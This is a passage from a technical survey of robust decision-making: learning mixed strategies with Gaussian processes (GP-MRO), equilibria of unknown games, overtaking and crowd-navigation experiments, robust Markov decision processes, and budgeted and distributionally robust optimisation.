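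Only the learner's choice of action changes. In step 2, the learner maximises the upper bounds averaged over Q, with weight 1 − χ, plus the upper bounds averaged over the adversary's weights, with weight χ. According to the appendix of the paper, the output is within ε of the best possible W, again with probability at least 1 − δ, if

T ≥ (1/ε²) ( χ² log(m)/2 + χβ_T √(32λγ_T log m) + 16β_T²λγ_T ).

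The main text prints the first term in the bracket as χ² log(m)/ε². This is a misprint, because the condition should reduce to the one in the theorem when χ = 1. With the illustrative values, the misprinted term would raise the number of samples from 70,800 to about 104,600.

Lowering χ saves few samples, because the last term of the correct formula does not depend on χ and the learner still has to find out the payoffs. At χ = 0.5, the formula gives about 67,300 samples.

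The proof treats the new problem as the old one with a different payoff table, in which each entry is χ times the original payoff plus 1 − χ times the action's average payoff under Q. Suppose the slower car usually steers right, and let Q put probability 1 on that. The car table becomes:

| Action | Slower car steers left | Slower car steers right |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake left | 1 − χ | 1 |
| Overtake right | χ | 0 |
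| Brake | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When χ is above 0.5, the even mixture of overtakes is still best, with a value of 0.5. When χ is below 0.5, steering left is the worst parameter for overtaking on the left, and overtaking on the left is the best action against steering left. The new table therefore has a saddle point, and the planner should always overtake on the left, which has a value of 1 − χ.

As χ falls past 0.5, the payoff in usual conditions jumps from 0.5 to 1, but the worst-case guarantee drops from 0.5 to 0. A planner cannot choose a compromise by adjusting χ, because the intermediate mixtures are optimal only at exactly 0.5, where they all tie. Setting a minimum for the worst-case payoff works better. With a minimum of 0.3, the planner overtakes on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.7 in usual conditions.

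### Limits of the method

The set of parameters must be finite, but this is not a serious restriction when θ has few coordinates. Suppose θ is a single number that ranges over ten length-scales. With the squared exponential kernel and B = 1, a grid of 50 values puts every possible θ within a tenth of a length-scale of a grid point, so the guarantee falls by at most 0.1 between grid points. Using 500 values would add little to the number of samples, since that number depends on m only through its logarithm. With several coordinates, the grid soon becomes too large to compute with. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context* (2025) studies a continuous parameter in a problem with a single action, and shows that the width of the confidence bounds changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. A similar bound could help control the error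 between grid points in GP-MRO.

The learner must know the norm bound B. If the true norm is higher, the confidence bounds may exclude the true payoffs, and the theorem no longer applies. A larger B is safer but requires more samples. In the example, raising B from 1 to 5 increases the requirement from 615,000 to about 1.7 million. The published tests give no guidance on choosing B, because they set β_T by hand, which removes B from the algorithm.

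Step 3 also requires control over θ during learning, which a simulator allows but a real road does not.

Step 2 can be the hardest part of a round. The weighted upper bound usually has many peaks, and the theorem assumes that the learner finds the highest. In the published experiments, the learner could check every action on a grid, but a grid with ten values for each of ten coordinates would contain ten billion actions. A search that always reaches at least a fraction α of the highest value still guarantees ατ* minus the same two error terms, by Chen and colleagues' argument for approximate best responses.

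With 70,800 samples, a standard implementation of the Gaussian process also has to handle a matrix of about five billion similarities, which takes 40 gigabytes of memory.

#### Exploratory actions in the output

The output gives equal weight to the learner's choice in each round, including choices it made only because it knew little about the action. After seven rounds in the car example, the learner has chosen overtaking on the left twice, overtaking on the right three times and braking twice. The resulting mixture guarantees 0.37. After 100 rounds, the mixture still brakes with probability 0.02 and guarantees about 0.49.

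The theorem allows for this loss, which shrinks as T grows. But with 40 rounds, each exploratory choice has a probability of 2.5 per cent, and some may be dangerous actions that a user would not want the car to repeat.

The planner can improve the output without further trials by solving a linear programme over the actions tried so far, with lower confidence bounds as payoffs. In the car example, the lower bounds after seven rounds are 0.9 for each overtake when it succeeds, 0 when it fails and 0.2 for braking. The programme returns the even mixture of overtakes and certifies a guarantee of 0.45, compared with a true guarantee of 0.5. If the planner keeps the highest lower bound recorded for each pair, the new mixture also satisfies the theorem. The proof shows that the uniform mixture meets the target when its payoffs are calculated from the lower bounds, and the programme finds probabilities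 that do at least as well.

### Gaussian processes and equilibria of unknown games

An optimal mixture and the adversary's optimal distribution form a Nash equilibrium, so methods for finding equilibria of games with unknown payoffs address a closely related problem. Many of these methods look for a pure equilibrium, which generalises the saddle point to other games, but the car table has no pure equilibrium.

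Al-Dujaili, Hemberg and O'Reilly (2018), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria for Black-Box Games*, score each combination of actions by the most any player could gain by switching. This score is zero at an equilibrium. They estimate a player's best available payoff as the model's mean payoff over that player's actions plus about 2.33 standard deviations. The learner usually tests the combination with the lowest estimated score, and occasionally one where the model is uncertain. After the last trial, it reports the combination with the lowest score found.

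In the car table, the true score is 1 for every combination with an overtake, because either the planner or the adversary would gain 1 by switching. The score is 0.7 for braking, because the planner could switch to the overtake on the free side. A search with accurate estimates would therefore report braking, as StableOpt does, but the planner could at least see from the score of 0.7 that braking is far from an equilibrium.

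*Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games* (Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti, 2019) studies games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as in robust optimisation. The opponent moves after seeing the first player's action. In the paper's example, an air-defence unit fires a heat-seeking missile at an aeroplane, which can then release a flare to deflect it. Randomising gains nothing against such an opponent, so the right target is τ and GP-MRO would have no advantage. One of the paper's algorithms uses as few simulations as possible to reach a stated confidence, and the other maximises confidence for a fixed number of simulations.

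In *No-Regret Learning of Nash Equilibrium for Black-Box Games via Gaussian Processes*, Han, Zhang and Chen (2024) add up how much each player could gain by switching actions and calculate confidence bounds for the total. Their algorithm, ARISE, discards combinations of actions whose lower bound is above zero and tests the remaining combination with the widest bounds. In the car table, every pair of single actions has a total of at least 0.7, so ARISE would discard them all once the bounds were narrow enough.

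Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium either. Han and colleagues handle it by treating each player's three probabilities as the action, so ARISE searches for a single point in the space of mixtures. This works well for three options. On the driving grid, however, a point would consist of 120 free probabilities for the planner and 10 for the other car, and learning a function of 130 coordinates takes far more data than learning a function of three. GP-MRO instead models the payoffs of individual pairs and constructs the mixture in the simulated game.

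The number of samples in the guarantee for ARISE grows as γ_T/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, whereas for GP-MRO it grows as γ_T²/ε². This is partly because Han and colleagues assume that the payoffs are a random draw from the Gaussian process, which allows narrower confidence bounds than GP-MRO's assumption of an arbitrary fixed function with a bounded norm.

Tay and colleagues (2023) had already proved, in *No-Regret Sample-Efficient Bayesian Optimization for Finding Nash Equilibria with Unknown Utilities*, that a Gaussian process method converges to pure equilibria. They also give an algorithm for finding mixed equilibria of unknown games with discrete actions, including games where the players' interests are not strictly opposed. This algorithm's goal is closer to GP-MRO's than the other methods' goals are. GP-MRO handles continuous actions but requires strictly opposed interests,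 which lets it use the minimax theorem and simple multiplicative weights.

#### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have developed parts of the problem that GP-MRO combines. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Nash Equilibria with Black-Box Utilities* (2025) combines rough evaluations with accurate ones that use more of a limited budget, but looks for pure equilibria. In robust optimisation, *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) and *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) both choose single actions. The first still uses StableOpt as a baseline, and the second looks for a solution that remains good enough under the largest possible disturbance.

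*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) aims to learn mixed strategies for unknown payoff tables with normally distributed noise. Thompson sampling means drawing a possible payoff table at random from the learner's current beliefs and acting as if it were correct. This also makes the learner explore, but without a hand-set β. However, the method is for finite tables, so it does not use the similarity between neighbouring steering angles.

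*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) works with a finite pool of strategies that grows as the algorithm finds new ones. The learner estimates how uncertain the equilibrium is by solving the game many times on resampled data, which takes little computation compared with running more simulations. One variant prioritises the strategy pairs that appear most often in the supports of these equilibria. GP-MRO has no direct measure of which payoffs matter to the final mixture, but the same resampling could in principle guide its last few trials.

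Two papers from October 2026 address continuous problems. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* (2026) covers games that unfold over time, such as an overtake in which both drivers keep adjusting. Its algorithm, GP-MARL, fits a Gaussian process to how the state changes after each move, builds a finite approximation of the game, solves it for an approximate equilibrium, and has the players act on the result to collect more data. In the overtaking example, GP-MARL would learn how the cars move, whereas GP-MRO learns the user's score. *DiffNash* (2026) represents mixed strategies with diffusion models, which can describe complicated distributions over many continuous actions without a grid. That could help with problems too large for the exhaustive search in step 2, but a diffusion model does not provide the confidence bounds that GP-MRO's guarantee depends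 on.

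## Where robust deterministic policies are overly conservative

Sessa and colleagues describe robust deterministic strategies as overly conservative, which can mean two things. One is that a policy guarantees less than another available policy would. In the car table, braking guarantees 0.3, while tossing a coin between the two overtakes guarantees an average of 0.5. The other is that a policy does poorly in ordinary conditions because it prepares for rare ones. If nine slower cars in ten steer right, always overtaking on the left earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.3 for braking.

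The best mixture raises a low guarantee by definition, but it improves ordinary results only in some problems and can make them worse. Suppose the slower car may also turn off the road. Staying behind it then scores 1 because the road soon clears, while overtaking scores 0.6 because it takes a needless risk.

| Strategy | Steers left | Steers right | Turns off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake left | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
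| Overtake right | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Overtake on either side with probability ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The even mixture still has the highest guarantee, 0.5. But if almost every slower car turns off, braking earns nearly 1, while the mixture earns only about 0.6.

### The driving experiment

Sessa and colleagues compared a learned mixed policy with a robust deterministic one in simulated overtaking. The autonomous car chooses a steering angle between −3 and 3 degrees and an acceleration between −10 and 1 metres per second squared, from a grid of 121 combinations. The slower car keeps a constant speed and chooses one of 11 steering angles between −6 and 6 degrees. To evaluate a pair of choices, the simulator holds both fixed for eight seconds and computes the cars' paths.

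The score is a sum of three terms. One rewards the distance the autonomous car travels along the road, another penalises it for leaving the road, and the third penalises it for coming so close to the other car that it would need emergency braking. The learner does not know these formulas and models the score with a sum of three kernels, one for each feature. Under this model, the worst parameter can still depend on the action, because the distance between the cars depends on what both of them do.

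For one starting position, GP-MRO returned a mixture of overtaking on the left and on the right after 100 rounds, while the best single action was to brake. The experimenters then gave a weight of 0.2 to the case where the slower driver has not noticed the other car and drives straight on. The mixture now favoured the right, but the best single action for the same weighted objective was still not to overtake.

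For the main test, they computed a mixture in advance for each of about 8,000 scenarios, which differ in the positions and speeds of the two cars. The learner requested a score only when its uncertainty about a pair was high enough, which happened 136 times. It must therefore have reused scores across scenarios, which is possible because only three features matter. If a user took 30 seconds over each score, scoring would take just over an hour. Real users might also dislike sudden swerves or hard braking, which none of the three features measures, and the learner would then need more scores.

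Each run lasted ten seconds. Every two seconds, the autonomous car found the scenario closest to its current situation and drew a new action from the mixture for that scenario. The deterministic policy used for comparison took the single action with the best worst-case score.

| | Learned mixed policy | Robust deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overtakes in 1,000 runs | 408 | 0 |
| Average final position of the autonomous car | 169.4 m | 123.1 m |
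| Average final position of the slower car | 139.8 m | 139.9 m |

In the other 592 runs with the mixed policy, the autonomous car braked behind the slower one and therefore finished at less than about 140 metres. Since the average over all the mixed-policy runs was 169.4 metres, the runs with an overtake must have averaged more than 210 metres.

### What the overtakes do and do not prove

The simulated slower driver in these runs was not a worst case. It chose each steering angle θ with a probability proportional to exp(g(θ)), where g is its own expected score for that angle, based on progress, staying on the road and keeping clear of the other car. If g lies between 0 and 1, as the autonomous car's score does, the driver steers largely at random. Its highest-scoring angle is then at most 2.7 times as likely as its lowest-scoring one, and no angle has a probability above 21 per cent, compared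 with 9 per cent for a uniform choice.

Against a driver like this, a fixed overtake may do as well as a random one, as it does in the car table when both steering directions are equally likely. The experiment shows that always braking makes much less progress against this driver, but it doesn't show that the overtakes had to be random.

To separate the two, the experimenters would have needed a deterministic policy chosen for its average score. They could have run it against the noisy driver and then against one who had learned the policy and tried to block it. A fixed overtake should do well against the noisy driver and badly against the blocking one. The weighted objective in the single-position example comes closest to this comparison, but it still puts 80 per cent of the weight on the worst case, and the experimenters did not test the resulting policy in the ten-second runs.

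The number of overtakes also does not measure safety, and the published table does not report collisions, near misses or emergency stops. The score penalises coming too close, but a formula fixed the size of that penalty. A heavier penalty could make braking the best strategy again, as in the car table with a crash scored at −5. Sessa and colleagues say they plan to use scores from real users in future work.

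All 1,000 runs started from the same positions and speeds, so the overtaking rate describes only one kind of encounter. The sampling error in that rate is small, about three percentage points either way.

The guarantee for GP-MRO does not cover a whole run either, because it applies to a single draw that the car keeps to, and the simulated car drew again every two seconds. By the second draw, the slower driver could see the car moving left and, if hostile, could block it from then on. The car might also draw left and then right, and weave across the road.

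### Mixed strategies against an opponent who replans

*Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2022) tested random paths against an opponent who actually tries to exploit them. In the paper's game of tag, a pursuer chases an evader inside a pentagon, and both have limited speed and acceleration.

A simplified version shows why the evader should randomise. Both players choose a position between −1 and 1, and the evader's payoff is the squared distance between them. A pursuer who can predict the evader's position goes there, so no single position guarantees the evader more than 0. If the evader instead picks one of the two ends by coin toss, a pursuer at position a faces an expected squared distance of

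½(1 − a)² + ½(1 + a)² = 1 + a²,

which is at least 1. The pursuer's best reply is to stand in the middle. The pursuer gains nothing from randomising, because squared distance is convex in the pursuer's own position.

In the full game, a neural network proposes a few candidate paths for each player, and a small payoff table over these paths determines the probability of choosing each one. Training adjusts the candidates to make each player more competitive. A pursuer with only two learned paths did better than one who mixed over 20 paths sampled in advance.

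Peters and colleagues then matched players who mixed over several paths against players restricted to one. The table shows the average distance between the players, adjusted for the effort each spent on steering and accelerating. Higher values are better for the evader.

| Planning | Pursuer | Evader mixes | Evader uses one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Mixes | 1.577 | 1.502 |
| Once | Uses one path | 1.672 | 1.370 |
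| Repeatedly | Mixes | 1.360 | 1.289 |
| Repeatedly | Uses one path | 1.463 | 0.903 |

When the players planned once, mixing raised the evader's lower result from 1.370 to 1.577 (15 per cent). When they replanned during the chase, mixing raised it from 0.903 to 1.360 (about 50 per cent). Replanning lowered all four values because the pursuer could react once the evader had started to move, but it hurt the predictable evader most. Randomising can thus remain valuable even though the pursuer soon sees each draw. The comparison covers only two types of pursuer, so these figures are not guaranteed against other types.

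A human driver ahead rarely tries to cause a collision, so the tag results are more relevant to pursuit, security and racing than to ordinary overtaking.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd can be as overcautious as the car that always brakes. In the freezing robot problem, as originally defined, the surroundings become so complex that the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024), which quotes this definition, argues that it is too narrow because robots become overcautious well before they stop, like an autonomous car creeping across an intersection. It cites one study in which performance was three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

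One cause of excessive caution, familiar from robust optimisation, is that every useful action may fail under some θ. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that if the planner allows for every path each pedestrian might take, these paths together can block all the robot's movements. Standing still then has the best worst case.

However, earlier work that this paper discusses argues that a robot can freeze even if it predicts everyone's path exactly, unless it also models how people cooperate. For example, a group walking towards the robot may leave no gap until the robot starts to move, and then step aside. In a payoff table where θ does not depend on x, every path is blocked, and so is any mixture of them. Randomising could help only after the planner changes the table so that θ depends on x.

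*Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation* (Sun, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) models this cooperation as a game. The robot and each pedestrian have a probability distribution over paths, and each aims to avoid collisions while staying close to its preferred route. The paper's algorithm, BRNE, updates the distributions until they reach an equilibrium. Here the probabilities describe uncertainty about who will make way. Using a single path for each person would mean assuming that people move exactly as predicted, which Sun and colleagues consider too assertive.

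In a test on 33 recorded scenes with an average of 44 pedestrians, BRNE had one collision with a pedestrian and never froze. The route planner it builds on had 37 collisions without BRNE, but it never froze either. Four other methods each had one failure that counted as freezing, a category that included hitting an obstacle or taking more than 60 seconds. The scenes were therefore a weak test of freezing, but BRNE greatly reduced collisions for a small increase in average travel time, from 17.7 to 19.0 seconds. The recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot, so the test provides little evidence about cooperation.

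In a simulation with five pedestrians who could react, BRNE came too close to someone in 18 of 100 runs and reached its goal in 8.3 seconds on average. ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance method, took 10.1 seconds but had no collisions. It had an advantage because the simulated pedestrians used it too. Even so, travel times alone would have made BRNE look better, so the collision figures missing from the overtaking study matter. Neither test compares mixed with single-path strategies in the same game, so they do not show how much of BRNE's performance comes from using probabilities.

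Cooperation also changes what an equilibrium guarantees. *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025) defines mixed equilibria for any number of moving agents and notes that a game may have several. Having several is harmless when one side's gain is the other's loss, because a player's strategy from any equilibrium then guarantees the same value. But two people who meet in a corridor can both pass on their own left or both on their own right, and they collide if each follows a different equilibrium.

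### Robust decisions in several steps

The usual model for a series of decisions is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the decision-maker sees the current state s and chooses an action a. The process then moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and pays a reward r(s, a, s′). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is

R(π, P) = E [ Σ_t γᵗ r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ],

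where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

If P is known, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, so the decision-maker need not randomise. In a robust MDP, the decision-maker knows only that P belongs to an uncertainty set and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return. Whether randomising helps then depends on which parts of P the adversary can choose separately.

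An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. It is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose separately for each state, but must choose the probabilities for all the actions in that state together.

#### The car table as a problem with one decision

Suppose the planner makes one decision behind the slower car, overtaking on the left with probability a, overtaking on the right with probability b and braking with probability c. Let p be the probability that the slower car steers left. In an s-rectangular set, the same p applies whichever action the planner draws, so the worst-case expected payoff is

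min over p of [ a(1 − p) + bp + 0.3c ] = min(a, b) + 0.3c.

As before, the even mixture of overtakes is best and guarantees 0.5.

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary can choose one probability, p_L, for an overtake on the left and another, p_R, for an overtake on the right. The worst case is

min over p_L and p_R of [ a(1 − p_L) + b p_R + 0.3c ] = 0.3c,

with p_L = 1 and p_R = 0. The slower car then always steers into the overtaking car, as if its driver had seen the action first. The planner should always brake, for a payoff of 0.3.

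Randomising does not help in any (s,a)-rectangular problem, because the worst case is chosen separately for each action. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with showing that these problems always have an optimal policy that is deterministic and the same at every step.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that deterministic policies are not always optimal for s-rectangular sets. According to *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024), they also showed how to compute an optimal randomised policy in polynomial time. Randomising does not always help, however. The 2024 paper also cites work by Li and Shapiro that uses saddle points to characterise when a deterministic policy is enough, and work by Wang and colleagues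 on a class of Wasserstein sets for which an optimal deterministic policy exists.

Assuming an (s,a)-rectangular set rules out any benefit from randomising, so a planner who then finds that a deterministic policy is optimal has not learned whether randomising would help. An s-rectangular set is more suitable if the other driver cannot respond until the next step, and an (s,a)-rectangular set is more suitable if the driver can respond within the same step. The overtaking simulations use two-second steps, and an attentive driver might well respond within that time.

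Excluding random policies can greatly reduce the performance that can be guaranteed. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) studies an organisation that will replace its current policy only if the new one is sure to be better. In one example, choosing between two actions with equal probability guarantees an improvement of ½, but no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement. The paper also proves that the loss from using only deterministic policies has no constant upper bound.

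#### A payoff table for each state

For s-rectangular sets that are compact and convex, the decision-maker can solve a small game in each state. The value v(s) of being in state s satisfies

v(s) = max over π(s) of [ min over P_s of Σ_a π(s, a) Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ],

where P_s is the adversary's choice in that state. The payoffs in each state's game include the discounted value of whatever comes next.

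Suppose that braking earns 0.03 and leaves the car behind the slower one, where the planner can decide again, while an overtake ends the problem with a payoff of 0 or 1. With γ = 0.9, braking forever is worth 0.03/(1 − 0.9) = 0.3, as in the original table. Let v be the value of being behind the slower car. Braking once is worth 0.03 + 0.9v and the even mixture of overtakes is worth 0.5, so

v = max(0.5, 0.03 + 0.9v).

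The solution is v = 0.5. Braking once is then worth 0.48, because the planner can still toss the coin at the next step, but overtaking now is slightly better. A planner restricted to deterministic policies gets only v = 0.3.

The standard method, value iteration, starts from any guess for v and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Grand-Clément explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Proving that the result is the best worst-case return is harder because the return over many steps is not generally concave in the policy and convex in P, so the usual minimax theorems do not apply directly. One proof applies a minimax theorem to the one-step game in each state and combines the results, which works because the adversary's choices in different states are independent.

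The optimal probabilities can be irrational. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and γ = ½, the optimal policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. A computer can only approximate such a policy. By contrast, a finite payoff table with rational entries always has an optimal mixture with rational probabilities.

#### When the past helps

Convexity matters when the decision-maker can learn from earlier steps. Suppose a commuter meets the same slower driver every morning, who either always steers left or always steers right. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, braking every day is worth 3 and tossing a coin every day to choose a side is worth 5. The commuter does better by tossing a coin on the first day, seeing which way the driver steers, and taking the free side from then on. This is worth 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5, whichever way the driver steers.

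The set of possible drivers here is s-rectangular but not convex, because p can only be 0 or 1. Grand-Clément uses a similar example to show that the best policy for such a set may have to depend on the past. If p could be anything between 0 and 1, the driver might steer left with probability ½ each day. Knowing the past would then not help, no policy could earn more than 5, and tossing a coin every day would again be optimal.

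The first two rows of the table below follow the summary in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), and the other two follow Grand-Clément.

| The adversary chooses | Policy needed for the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Separately for each state and action | A fixed action in each state |
| Separately for each state, from a convex set | Fixed probabilities in each state |
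| Separately for each state, from a non-convex set | May depend on the past |
| With links between states | May depend on the past |

#### Choices linked across states

The same driver is present throughout a real overtake, so an adversary who can choose a new steering habit in every state is too powerful. Linking the adversary's choices across states makes the model more realistic but usually much harder to solve. Grand-Clément proves that even calculating the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard. The best policy may also depend on the starting state. In one example, a decision-maker who is certain to start in a particular state should always take the first action there, but one who is equally likely to start in either of two states should take it only half of the time. The adversary's choice that is worst for the decision-maker in one state is best in the other, so an adversary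 who does not know the starting state cannot make both bad at once.

Some linked sets still allow a deterministic optimal policy. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proves this for r-rectangular sets, in which a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities and the adversary chooses each factor separately. Ice on the road is such a factor if it worsens every manoeuvre that depends on grip, because the same choice by the adversary is then worst for all of them. The slower car's steering direction is different, because steering either way blocks one overtake and clears the other.

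Other links can easily make the best policy hard to find. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a model in which a policy's worst-case return is easy to calculate, but finding the best policy is NP-hard, with or without randomisation, if the policy may depend only on the current state and time. For a single decision, a good mixture can be easy to compute even when the best single action is not, but that advantage disappears here. When a policy randomises afresh at every step, its return depends on products of probabilities from different steps, so the problem is no longer a linear programme. Methods that improve the policy gradually can also get stuck at a local optimum.

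*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that linking the costs in different states can make finding even an approximately optimal policy NP-hard, even when the transition probabilities are (s,a)-rectangular. In the paper's construction, this holds for any permitted error below γ²/(2(2 − γ)), which is about 0.37 when γ = 0.9.

The outlook is better when only the long-run average reward counts. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) shows how to turn a learning algorithm into an optimal robust policy for linked sets if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. A driver who meets the slower car only once cannot learn this way, but the commuter can, because the effect of a bad first coin toss on the average disappears over many mornings.

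#### Choosing among equally robust policies

Several policies can have the same worst-case return but differ in ordinary conditions. Suppose the planner could also stay behind the slower car in a position that gives a return of 0.3 if that car steers left and 0.6 if it steers right. This option and ordinary braking both guarantee 0.3, so a deterministic planner that ranks policies only by worst-case return may not choose the better one.

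*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds rules for breaking such ties. One picks a robust policy that is also optimal under the most favourable transition probabilities. Another compares derivatives of the return with respect to those probabilities. In tests with s-rectangular sets, where an agent moves across a slippery grid, standard value iteration returned the first optimal actions it found. The first rule less than doubled the computing time, and the second added less than 10 per cent. Both rules can improve results outside the worst case without randomising or lowering the worst-case guarantee, but they cannot raise that guarantee above that of the best policy already available.

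## Other ways to make robust choices less conservative

The tie-breaking rules for robust MDPs choose a single action and judge it by its worst case. Other remedies for excessive caution also choose a single action, but they narrow the set of worst cases or change how the decision-maker judges an action. Most require the decision-maker to choose an extra number, such as χ in GP-MRO's weighted objective, and a bad choice can undo the benefit.

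### A smaller uncertainty set

The simplest remedy is to leave out the parameters that seem too unlikely to matter. The decision-maker replaces Θ with a smaller set Θ′ and looks for

max over x of [ min over θ in Θ′ of f(x, θ) ].

If the planner in the car table rules out the slower car steering left, overtaking on the left guarantees a payoff of 1. If the slower car steers left anyway, the payoff is 0, and braking would have been better.

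Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, study how the size of the set affects the guarantee. In one of their examples, a clinician chooses a treatment for a patient whose cholesterol reading may vary. If θ₀ is the recorded reading and ε is the largest variation the clinician allows for, treatment x guarantees

V(x, ε) = min over all θ within ε of θ₀ of f(x, θ).

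Neither V nor the best guarantee that any treatment offers can rise as ε grows, because the wider range still contains every reading in the narrower one. A clinician who underestimates ε may therefore believe that a treatment is safer than it is.

The paper's main contribution is a way to decide which data to collect. The learner can request treatment outcomes from a pool of other patients, one at a time. It calculates the probability that each treatment is the robust choice for the new patient, then requests the outcome expected to reduce the uncertainty about that choice the most. An earlier method does the same for the treatment that is best at θ₀, ignoring possible variation.

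In a test on artificial data with three treatments, the robust method had better average and worst-case outcomes than five other methods when ε was 0.3 or 0.5. Without disturbance, the earlier method identified the best treatment more often. The robust method did best when its ε roughly matched the actual disturbance. Small values of ε worked best for disturbances of up to 0.1, while 0.3 and 0.5 worked better for disturbances of up to 0.3.

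Harikumar and colleagues tested the robust method on records of osteoarthritis patients, where the decision was when to schedule a follow-up. The method matched or beat the others on most measures at ε = 0.7, but its performance deteriorated at ε = 20. They attribute the decline to excessive pessimism and leave stronger theoretical guarantees to future work.

### A budget of uncertainty

When many quantities are uncertain, a decision-maker can keep the full range of each one but limit how many reach their worst values at once. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) accept a solution that is suboptimal for the expected data so that it stays feasible and near optimal when the data change. The price of robustness is this loss under the expected data.

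For a choice among items with uncertain costs, the problem is

min over x of [ max over δ of Σ_i x_i (c_i + δ_i ĉ_i) ], with 0 ≤ δ_i ≤ 1 and Σ_i δ_i ≤ Γ.

Here x_i is 1 if the decision-maker chooses item i and 0 otherwise, c_i is the item's expected cost, and ĉ_i is the largest possible increase in that cost. The budget Γ limits the total of the increases, each measured as a fraction of its maximum. Setting Γ = 0 ignores the uncertainty, and setting it to the number of items gives Soyster's fully cautious approach. If the original problem is a linear programme, so is the robust version.

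Suppose a solution uses 100 items whose costs vary independently and symmetrically by up to 1 unit each. By Hoeffding's inequality, the total increase exceeds Γ with probability at most exp(−Γ²/200). A budget of Γ = 24.5 therefore covers the total increase with a probability of at least 95 per cent, while protecting against the worst case requires a budget of 100.

The saving disappears if the decision-maker sets Γ by the number of available items but the solution uses only a few. With 100 items available and 20 in use, a budget of 24.5 lets all 20 costs reach their maximum together. A variable budget, which depends on the items in use, need only be about 11 for the same probability. In tests on a knapsack problem, variable budgets reduced the price of robustness by 18 per cent on average.

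The car table has only one uncertain quantity, so a budget makes sense only over several overtakes. Suppose the planner meets ten slower cars and assumes that at most Γ of them steer left. Always overtaking on the left guarantees a total of 10 − Γ, compared with 3 for always braking, so overtaking is better if Γ is 6 or less. Tossing a coin each time has an expected total of 5 whatever the cars do, so with Γ = 6 it still beats the best fixed action, which guarantees 4.

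The probability calculation fails if the deviations have a common cause. If the road slopes to the left, all ten cars may drift left, and always overtaking on that side would earn nothing.

### An uncertain probability distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation is useful when the decision-maker has an estimate of how likely each parameter is but does not fully trust it. The criterion is

max over x of [ min over Q in 𝒰 of E f(x, θ) ], with θ drawn from Q,

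where 𝒰 is the ambiguity set, usually all distributions within some distance of the estimate.

Suppose the planner estimates that one slower car in ten steers left. The table shows the highest expected payoff it can guarantee as it allows for larger errors in that estimate.

| Probability of steering left | Best single action | Its guarantee | Guarantee of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1 | Overtake left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
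| At most 0.3 | Overtake left | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| At most 0.6 | Overtake left | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | Brake | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the estimate is fairly reliable, the planner can overtake on the left every time and doesn't need to randomise. Randomising helps only when the probability of steering left could exceed ½.

#### Learning the objective at the same time

*Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) applies this criterion to an objective known only from noisy samples. It measures the distance between distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference in average value over all functions with norm at most 1 for a chosen kernel. In the car example, if the kernel gives the two steering directions a similarity of k, distributions with probabilities p and p′ of steering left are |p − p′| √(2 − 2k) apart. The distance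 is smaller when the directions are more similar, because smooth functions then have similar values at both.

In each round, their algorithm finds, for each action, the distribution in 𝒰 that gives the lowest average upper confidence bound. It then selects the action for which this lowest average is highest. With a simulator, it tests that action at the parameter where the objective is most uncertain, as GP-MRO does. If 𝒰 stays fixed, the reported action falls short of the best single action by an amount of order β_T √(γ_T/T), the same rate as for StableOpt.

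If the learner doesn't control θ, it may never observe the parameters that matter. The bound on total regret then has an extra term proportional to T and to the radius of 𝒰. Kirschner and colleagues think this term is unavoidable without further assumptions. It grows only as √T if the parameters come from one fixed distribution and the learner shrinks 𝒰 around the observed frequencies.

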